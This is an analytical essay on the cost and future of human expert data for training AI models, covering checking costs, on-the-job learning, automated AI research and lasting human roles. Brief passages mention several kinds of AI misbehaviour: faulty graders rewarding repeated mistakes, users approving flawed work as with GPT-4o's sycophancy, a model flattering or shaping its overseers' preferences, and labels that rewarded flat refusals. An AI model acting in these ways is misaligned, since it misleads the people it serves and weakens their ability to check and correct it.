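Checking models' work adds back some of the human hours that automation saves. If a person needs six minutes to check what would have been an hour of human work, models must take over about 77% of the work before total human hours fall in the first year. If checking takes more than about 18 minutes, total hours rise even if models do all of the original work.

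Cost is also a limit. If nothing offset the growth in hours and prices kept up with it, a laboratory that paid $2,000 for a task would pay about $70,000 for a harder one three years later. Laboratories would probably buy far fewer tasks well before then, unless the harder ones were also worth far more to them.

A training method that needed fewer tasks would change the estimate most. If a model could learn as much from 100 tasks as it now learns from 1,000, a laboratory could order 90% fewer tasks, even if each one still needed an expert.

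### Does buying skills one by one show that models learn poorly?

Dwarkesh (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that training models in advance on Excel and web browsers is pointless if they will soon learn on the job, as people do, without first rehearsing every program they might use. If they won't, he argues, AI that can do nearly all office work isn't close.

Dwarkesh describes a biologist who had been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is easy to train for. Dwarkesh thinks this misses the point, because it wouldn't pay to build a training set for how one lab prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task. A data firm couldn't sell such a set to many customers either.

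In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh estimates that a person takes in the equivalent of about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. He also claims that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, but he cites only job advertisements and gives no count.

Making models larger is unlikely to close the gap. A widely used formula for a model's error in predicting text is

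$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters on the right are constants. An infinitely large model would have no error from the middle term, so the last term could be larger for the same total error, and the model would need less data. With the constants from Chinchilla, the 2022 DeepMind study behind the formula, the two terms are nearly equal when a developer uses its computing power optimally. The last term could then grow by a factor of about 1.8. Since $\beta$ is 0.28, the model would need about $1.8^{1/0.28}$, or roughly eight to nine, times less data. Dwarkesh rounds this to ten. But the formula describes pretraining, so we can't use it to estimate how many expert tasks reinforcement learning needs.

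Dwarkesh's comparison shows that models learn inefficiently, but laboratories' purchases of training tasks are weaker evidence about how long this will last. As he says, a laboratory pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so even expensive training can be worth buying. Laboratories also have customers who want better slide decks now, and human data costs little compared with computing. A laboratory that thought models would probably learn on the job within three years could sensibly buy slide-deck tasks in the meantime, in case it was wrong.

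One defence of buying expert data is that laboratories need it to build an automated AI researcher. Dwarkesh has a good reply, which is that such a researcher wouldn't need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint. But his reply only shows that the slide decks serve another purpose, and earning money from office workers is an obvious one.

The argument also depends on how far training in one skill improves others. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Chetan Rane, who heads agent and environment products at Scale AI, says that some generalisation happens but has "fundamental limitations". Scale has a commercial interest in this view, because it would sell less if skills carried over easily. DeepSeek's generated tasks did improve its model's use of unfamiliar software, so some skill can carry over.

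Some skills are hard for models to practise. Dwarkesh says in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it from the same starting point. Checking whether a model ordered the right item from Amazon is easy, but Amazon would block a thousand agents trying the same purchase. Developers therefore pay people to copy websites. Models may soon do this work themselves, but nobody can faithfully copy an election and rerun it a thousand times.

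Dwarkesh suggests that models could learn such skills on the job. One possible method is on-policy self-distillation. After a week on a project, a model with the whole record of that work in its context makes better predictions than it did at the start. Training then adjusts the original model to make similar predictions without the record. The method only requires that the model learned the right things during the week, so it works without a grader for the outcome.

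He imagines that by the end of 2027 a user might give an AI a thumbs up or down after a week's work, and the base model would learn from the approved weeks. In December 2025 he had thought human-level learning on the job could take another five to ten years. The two forecasts are compatible if early versions are much less capable than a person.

If this works, ordinary customers will supply for free much of what experts now sell. But Cursor's suggestion model learns one narrow skill from over 400 million requests a day, and no single office produces nearly that much data. Relying on a thumbs up also repeats the problem OpenAI had with GPT-4o, because the user may approve a week of work with an error nobody has noticed.

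### What would automated AI research change?

Davidson expects AI research to be among the first kinds of work to be fully automated, because laboratories employ the experts and can test code by running it. Automated researchers would make training tasks and look for a method that learns as efficiently as people do. Such learning is possible, since people do it. He thinks developers might then need only a small sample of human tasks to confirm that the method works in other fields.

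Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, told Transformer that missing data would slow this down. Much of what a researcher or chip engineer knows has never been written down, and some of it depends on experiments nobody has run. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, he expects that collecting enough data would take months and that the first attempt to use it would fail. Such problems could add several years. McIntyre, who has an interest in selling structured data, also doubts that recordings of experts at work would be structured enough for current training methods.

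A better learning method could reduce the number of examples a model needs, but it couldn't supply facts that nobody has recorded. If only one technician knows that a certain machine drifts in humid weather, a model can learn this only from the technician or from observations of the machine. This supports Reed's view that new data is needed, but not that commissioned tasks are, because a model used in the factory might pick up the fact there.

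By September 2026, AI companies were reporting that their models did part of their research. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its research priorities, and according to Help Net Security, more than half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

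By Anthropic's figures, the share of work that Claude did not lead fell by about a quarter in six months. At that rate, it would fall by about 45% in a year, well below the 70% in the calculation above. The comparison is loose, because leading a piece of work isn't the same as saving someone's hours, and progress may speed up. AI research is also an unusually favourable case, and there is no similar measurement for making legal or medical tasks.

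### Which roles will last longest?

Supplying facts is probably the easiest human role to replace. Models can already state most widely published facts and search for others, so paying a pharmacist to write out standard doses makes little sense. People will still have to supply knowledge that exists only inside a company or in someone's memory, until models are present where the work happens and can gather it through questions and observation.

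Demonstrating skills comes next. Developers mainly need people to demonstrate tasks the model never gets right, so the need tends to end field by field, long before the model becomes reliable.

The work of checking graders should last longer. A faulty grader can reward the same mistake thousands of times, whereas a bad demonstration spoils only one example. A second model may miss the same fault as the first, so laboratories need some evidence from outside the models. They may not need much, since Buckley and colleagues greatly improved a medical AI judge with physicians' scores on a few dozen cases. This role also depends on people being able to recognise good work. If models become better than the best lawyers, a lawyer may need AI help to find the models' mistakes, and it will be hard to know whether that help is reliable.

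The role people will keep longest is deciding what outcome to aim for. Furman distinguishes reproducing what his economists did from working out what to do next. For the latter, he says, the question becomes whether AI should replace people rather than whether it could.

Part of this role can clearly be automated. For example, if a mining company's board must choose between a safe investment and a risky one with a higher expected return, a model could predict the directors' choice from their past decisions, perhaps better than they could themselves. But only the choice they make can show whether the prediction was right. If the directors stopped making choices, nobody could check the model's later predictions.

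The board could also let the model decide, as it might let a manager decide. No technical barrier prevents this, so in that sense even the choice of outcome can be automated. The directors would still have to check the results occasionally to know whether they approved. Their approval would be less informative if the model had influenced what they wanted, as a flattering or persuasive adviser can.

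Records of past choices cannot permanently replace people's input, because people change their minds. Anthropic's older labels rewarded flat refusals that the company later disliked. More training on those labels would not have revealed the change, so someone had to say that the standard was now different.

Deciding how AI models should behave may provide very little paid work. Anthropic replaced human labels for harmlessness with 16 short principles, and a handful of people can write such a list for a model that millions use. Users and managers will make many of the remaining decisions as part of their ordinary lives. Expertise doesn't always give someone the right to make these decisions. A doctor can explain the risks of an operation better than the patient can, but the patient decides whether to have it.
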